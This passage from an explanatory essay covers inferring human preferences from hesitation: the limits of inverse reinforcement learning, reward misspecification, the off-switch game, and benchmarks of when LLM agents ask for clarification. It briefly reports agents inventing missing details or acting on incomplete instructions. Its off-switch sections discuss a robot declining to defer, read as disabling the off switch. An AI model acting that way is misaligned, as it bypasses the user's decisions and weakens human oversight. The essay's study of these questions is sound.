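In the drift-diffusion model, these two explanations can predict exactly the same behaviour. With a boundary of 1 and a gap of 0.2 in favour of the job, the person accepts 60% of the time and takes 0.99 units of time on average. If the gap is 4 but fear pushes the running total towards refusing at a rate of 3.8, the drift is again 0.2. The person then accepts just as often and takes just as long, so even watching them face the same decision a thousand times wouldn't show which explanation is right.

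The difference matters to anyone trying to help, because by turning down the job the person would lose very little if the gap is 0.2, but something they badly want if it is 4. Choosing between these explanations also means deciding whether the fear is an obstacle to what the person wants or a sensible part of it.

### Any preference fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They assume that the system already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't help.

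Even then, every reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, because there is always a planner that would produce that behaviour, such as one that ignores the rewards and always does what the person does. If the system has no other information, then whatever it does, its RL regret will be at least half the largest possible amount under some compatible reward function.

Preferring the simplest explanation would favour some absurd ones very strongly if simplicity is measured, as Armstrong and Mindermann measure it, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function.

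| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Everything is worth 0 | Does what the person does, whatever the rewards |
| Whatever the person does is worth 1, anything else 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Whatever the person does is worth −1, anything else 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Any explanation of a person's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that reproduces it. The explanations in the table add only a few lines to that program. An explanation that most people would accept is probably longer, because it also has to specify the person's biases. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to separate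 effects like this from what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step without proving it, but another of their results doesn't depend on it. If we reverse the sign of every reward in a sensible explanation and add an instruction for the planner to reverse them back, an explanation in which someone likes tea and chooses well becomes one in which they hate tea and choose badly. The behaviour is identical and the program is barely longer. The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry, because changing the sign of both β and the rewards leaves every probability the same. Researchers avoid the problem by requiring β to be positive, which is sensible but can't be confirmed by any choice the person makes.

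The length of a program depends on the programming language, so these results apply only to languages that can express the basic steps briefly. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest only if they already knew the right explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra assumptions normative because they concern which preferences are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They point out that people often agree about each other's motives, so people must share many of these assumptions. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, by Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), the modeller imposes the normative part and the system learns the rest, such as how biased a person's beliefs are, from behaviour.

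The theorem therefore rules out learning preferences from behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that ordinary assumptions work badly. How well they work depends on how much harm a slightly wrong assumption does.

### The cost of a wrong model

Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which a wrong model of a person leads to a wrong inference from delay. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. One system assumes that she chooses optimally apart from random noise. An optimal person would do the task at once or never, so after six days this system assigns a very high probability to her not caring about it. When she finally does the task, that probability returns to roughly where it started, because the system now attributes her whole record to noise. A system that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability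 to her not caring.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, smaller errors in a system's model of human behaviour don't lead to smaller errors in the reward function it infers. If actions vary continuously, like the force of a push, then for any set of observed actions there is a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the system assumes but whose reward function is far from the one it infers. This person has to be very peculiar. The one in the paper's example follows the Boltzmann rule except under a narrow range of reward functions, where they give a billion times more weight to actions very close to the one the system happened to observe.

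Under an extra condition, the news is better:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

Here the model error is the average difference between the assumed and the real probabilities of the person's actions, and c is a positive constant. Halving the model error halves the limit on the reward error. The condition is roughly that once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again.

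Fear of a strongly wanted option can break this condition. A person may be less likely to put off replying to a good job offer than to a mediocre one, but an offer good enough to change their life may frighten them into putting it off too. The same delay could then mean that the offer is mediocre or that it is wonderful.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the learning system a series of models of the player, ranging from near-perfect play to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred reward. This is encouraging, but each improved model was made by mixing in more of the imitation. A researcher who has no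 accurate imitation to mix in might correct one bias and introduce another.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the Boltzmann model can tolerate when it has unlimited data.

| Error in the system's assumptions | What it still learns correctly |
|---|---|
| The value of β, if the person has one β in every situation | How all courses of action rank |
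| The kind of noise, if the best action is always the most likely | Which courses of action are best |
| How much the person discounts later rewards | Nothing guaranteed |
| What each action leads to | Nothing guaranteed |

A model that assumes perfect choice is not robust to any of these errors. The guarantee in the second row covers many kinds of hesitation. If a person becomes more erratic when decisions are hard but still usually picks the best option, the system can learn which option that is. There is no such guarantee if the person is so frightened of the best option that they usually avoid it.

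Skalse and Abate found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that the learned reward function can be far from the right one even when the assumed discount rate is almost right. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every course of action the same way. However small the error in the discount rate, the distance can be at least 0.5, which they consider very large. In 2022, they had presumed that a small error in the discount rate would lead to only a small error in the reward function.

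A simple example suggests why. Suppose someone gets a reward of 900 for entering a room and −1,000 for leaving it on the next step. If they multiply rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay, the visit is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0 and doesn't affect where they go. If they multiply by 0.91, it is worth −10, which could outweigh many smaller preferences. The example needs large rewards that almost cancel out, which may be rare in real preferences. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid part of the problem, as long as the true one isn't ruled out.

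They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring errors by the plain distance between the numbers in two reward functions. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing any preference. A very small reward function and its negative are close together but imply opposite preferences.

### Near-duplicate options

The Boltzmann model also has a more specific flaw in how it handles similar options. Suppose two equally good routes lead to a destination, one to the left of an obstacle and one to the right. The formula gives each a probability of 50%. If we add two more routes on the right that are almost identical to the existing one, the probability of going left falls to 25%, although the person still has essentially the same choice.

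Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this online in *LESS is More*. When people had one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another 37 people had one good route on the left and three on the right, and 41% of them went left. Given the first result, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% would.

The researchers' own model, LESS, divides each option's weight by its total similarity to all the options, including itself:

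P(option) ∝ exp(reward) / total similarity

If the three routes on the right count as identical, each has a total similarity of 3 and a third of the usual weight. Together they weigh as much as the route on the left, so LESS predicted that 47.5% of people would still go left. The observed 41% was compatible with this, but 37 people were too few to rule out a moderate effect of the extra routes. In practice, LESS measures similarity on a continuous scale. If each route on the right were only half similar to each of the other two, its total similarity would be 2, and with equal rewards LESS would predict that 40% go left.

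The flaw also distorts what a system infers from a choice. Suppose a person goes left, and the system considers the same three possibilities as it did for tea and coffee: left is 1 better, the sides are equal, or right is 1 better. With one route on each side and β at 1, the system infers a 49% probability that the person prefers left. With three routes on the right, it infers 57%, because the Boltzmann model now assigns a lower probability to going left.

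Pauses can be near-duplicates too. A system might list ten slightly different lengths of pause as separate options, alongside taking the tea at once. If all eleven options have the same reward, the formula gives a 91% probability that the person will pause. A quick choice would then look like evidence of a strong preference just because of how the modeller divided up time.

### When imperfect choices reveal more

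An imperfect chooser can be easier to learn from than a perfect one. Someone who prefers tea and never makes mistakes takes it every time, whether its utility is 0.1 or 3 higher than the alternative's. A Boltzmann chooser with β at 1 takes it 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 95% when it is 3, so the frequency of their mistakes shows how strongly they prefer it. Chan, Critch and Dragan showed in *Human irrationality* (2021) that knowing the type of irrationality can make inference more accurate than it would be if the person chose optimally.

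The system does need to know the type of irrationality. In their simulations, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice another. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the other, although the person never compared them.

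Difficult decisions can also be informative because they can put tighter limits on how much someone prefers one outcome to another. Suppose someone carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is high enough. If they leave it at home when the chance is 5% and take it when the chance is 90%, getting wet could be anywhere from 1.1 to 20 times as bad as carrying an umbrella. If they leave it at home at 28% and take it at 32%, the ratio must be between about 3.1 and 3.6.

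Laidlaw and Russell proved more generally, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), that a system can recover a person's preferences exactly only if its data include decisions arbitrarily close to the point where the person would switch. They acknowledge that these decisions are probably the hardest to make, so there is a trade-off between easy questions and informative answers. A system that discarded every hesitant choice would lose much of its most informative data. But if people often misjudge the chance of rain or choose carelessly near the switching point, those data will also be the least reliable.

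### Measuring something else

Extra measurements can help separate the two explanations for the pause over the job offer. Suppose the employer adds a trial period that halves the person's fear without changing how much they want the job. If the gap is 0.2 and fear plays no part, the trial period changes nothing. If the gap is 4, halving the fear raises the drift from 0.2 to 2.1, so the average decision time falls from 0.99 to 0.46 and the person accepts 98.5% of the time.

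A trial period might also make the job more attractive, though, and then the person would decide faster under either explanation. The experiment works only if we assume that the trial period changes the person's fear and not their preference. This assumption may be easier to defend than one about why the person paused.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how the person reaches the decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is behaving as though his is stronger. Alice calls, so the hand ends and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have worked out from his behaviour that he probably will. These two reward functions are exact opposites, and both lead her to call.

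If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Even this would work only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" actually represents that probability. With a human brain, researchers would first have to find out which activity represents the cards, Bob or the money.

Asking people why they hesitated may be the easiest measurement, but their answers are also behaviour. Taking "I was scared" at face value assumes that the person is honest and understands their own motives. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

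### The value of deferring

An assistant often has to act before it knows why someone hesitated. Suppose the person with the job offer still hasn't replied, and their AI assistant can book a cheap, non-refundable flight. The booking is worth 10 if moving is right for them and −20 if it isn't, and the assistant estimates a 70% chance that moving is right.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, provide a way to work out whether the assistant should let the person decide. A robot has a plan whose value to the person is U, which the robot doesn't know exactly. It can carry out the plan, with an average value of E[U]. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the plan and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off. If the person always decides correctly, they allow the plan when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, so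 this third option has an average value of E[max(U, 0)]. Subtracting the better of the other two options gives

value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. The difference is zero only if the robot already knows whether the plan is good or bad.

Booking the flight without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 on average. If the assistant defers, it books only in the good cases, which is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7 on average. Deferring is therefore worth 6 more than booking without asking.

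This value is lower when people make mistakes. In the next table, the person allows or stops the booking according to the Boltzmann rule.

| Person's β | Allow a good booking | Allow a bad booking | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 100% | 0% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 12% | 3.4 |
| 0.02 | 55% | 40% | 0.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | −0.5 |

At the bottom of the table, the assistant would do better to ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

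value of deferring = σ² × sensitivity − |μ| × P(overruled)

Sensitivity is the average rise in the chance of approval for each extra unit of U. The person overrules the robot by reversing its best guess. So the robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain and when the person's decision more closely tracks what is good for them.

Designers can't solve the problem by making robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is too uncertain will keep handing decisions back to humans and be too inefficient to be useful (*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, 2017).

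### Deferring to someone who can't decide

In the original off-switch game, the person always gives an answer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) includes people who can't tell two options apart when the options' values differ by less than a threshold. When such a person can't decide, deferring leads to a set of two possible results, one for each option, with a small penalty for the lack of a clear answer.

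Suppose the threshold is 1 and the robot is certain that its plan is 0.5 better than doing nothing. Deferring then leads to a result of either 0.5 or 0, minus the penalty, so the robot should act. If the robot is uncertain, whether it should defer depends on how it compares a set of two possible results with a single number. A cautious robot defers only if the worse result is at least as good as acting or doing nothing, while a more optimistic one defers if the better result is.

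Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations of the ordinary noisy version of the game, in which the robot learned from 30 choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. The researchers interpret not deferring as disabling the off switch, which is a strong reading because an assistant can act without asking and still let the person stop it later. The warning is still relevant to many learned reward models, which also give just one number for each option.

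If the person doesn't reply, the result depends on whether the assistant lets the fare expire or books it. The table gives the value of deferring to someone who decides correctly whenever they reply.

| When the person doesn't reply | Let the fare expire | Book the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time, whether or not the flight is right | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Half the time if it's wrong, 10% if it's right | 5.3 | 3.0 |
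| Half the time if it's right, 10% if it's wrong | 2.5 | 5.4 |

The assistant should treat silence as a no if people go quiet because they have doubts, but make the booking if they go quiet because they are afraid of something they want. Both kinds of person may look the same from outside, so choosing a default for silence means assuming something about why people hesitate.

### Ask, wait, take a reversible step or guess

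The assistant can choose among four main policies. The figures below are each policy's average value in the flight example, including its costs.

| Policy | If it goes well | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, at a cost of 1 for the interruption | 6: the person knows the answer | 2.5: half the time they can't answer, and the fare expires |
| Wait for the person to decide | 3.5: half the time they decide before the fare expires | 0: they never decide in time |
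| Book a refundable ticket for 2 extra | 5: they cancel if they don't want it | 2: they forget to cancel half the unwanted tickets |
| Book the cheap ticket now | 1: the 70% estimate is right | −5: the real chance is only 50% |

Asking is best if the person knows what they want. If they are undecided, the refundable ticket is often better, because it lets them decide later. But people may keep the ticket by default, as many employees kept their pension rate, so a reversible step can become permanent. A reminder before the refund deadline would reduce this risk. Waiting makes sense if delay does little harm and the person is likely to learn something useful in the meantime, and guessing makes sense if a mistake would do little harm.

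The assistant may not need to know why the person hesitated. Suppose the options are either nearly equal or as high-stakes as in the original example. If they are nearly equal, so that the booking is worth 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, the value of deferring is only 0.25. Asking reduces the payoff by 1, so the net loss is 0.75. If the stakes are high, asking produces a net gain of 5. The assistant should therefore ask whenever the chance of high stakes is more than 13%, even if the options are much more likely to be nearly equal.

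Skalse and Abate also recommend considering methods that choose actions assuming the learned reward function may be wrong. These could help an assistant decide when to take a reversible step, but they don't remove the need to judge which mistakes would be serious.

### When AI assistants ask

Language models often guess when they should ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) says developers mainly train them to answer questions, not to recognise when they need more information. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites tests in which ten language models asked too few questions, especially later in a conversation. It also cites tests in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

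*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) measured how coding agents respond to incomplete instructions for managing software systems. DeepSeek-v4 asked the user a question in only 1.7% of runs and acted in 83%. Claude Haiku asked in 38% or 45%, depending on the software that ran it. The software mattered more for Codex-5.1-mini, which asked in 32% of runs with OpenAI's own Codex software but only 10.5% with OpenCode. With OpenCode, it often did a trial run that changed nothing, without asking for the missing information. A trial run is safe, but the task remains unfinished if the user doesn't know that the agent needs something from them.

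Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models merely instructed to ask more questions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the log-probability of the correct answer. If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log(4), or about 1.4. A separate reward trains the model to ask when a request is ambiguous and to answer when it is clear.

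Other training methods also show good results. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including instructions that were already clear. The second figure matters because an agent that asked about everything would score 100% on the first.

An assistant can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) counts this separately from asking a question and from failing to notice the ambiguity. Stating an assumption works well for a research report, since the user can correct it and ask for another version, but it is much riskier when the assistant is booking a non-refundable flight.

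These tests mostly concern information that the user has but left out. Someone who hasn't decided whether to move abroad can't supply the answer, however good the question is. If the assistant asks whether to book the flight and accepts only yes or no, it may record a settled preference that the user doesn't have, as with the forced answers in the kidney experiment. It should also accept "I haven't decided", which would be a good reason to offer the refundable ticket.
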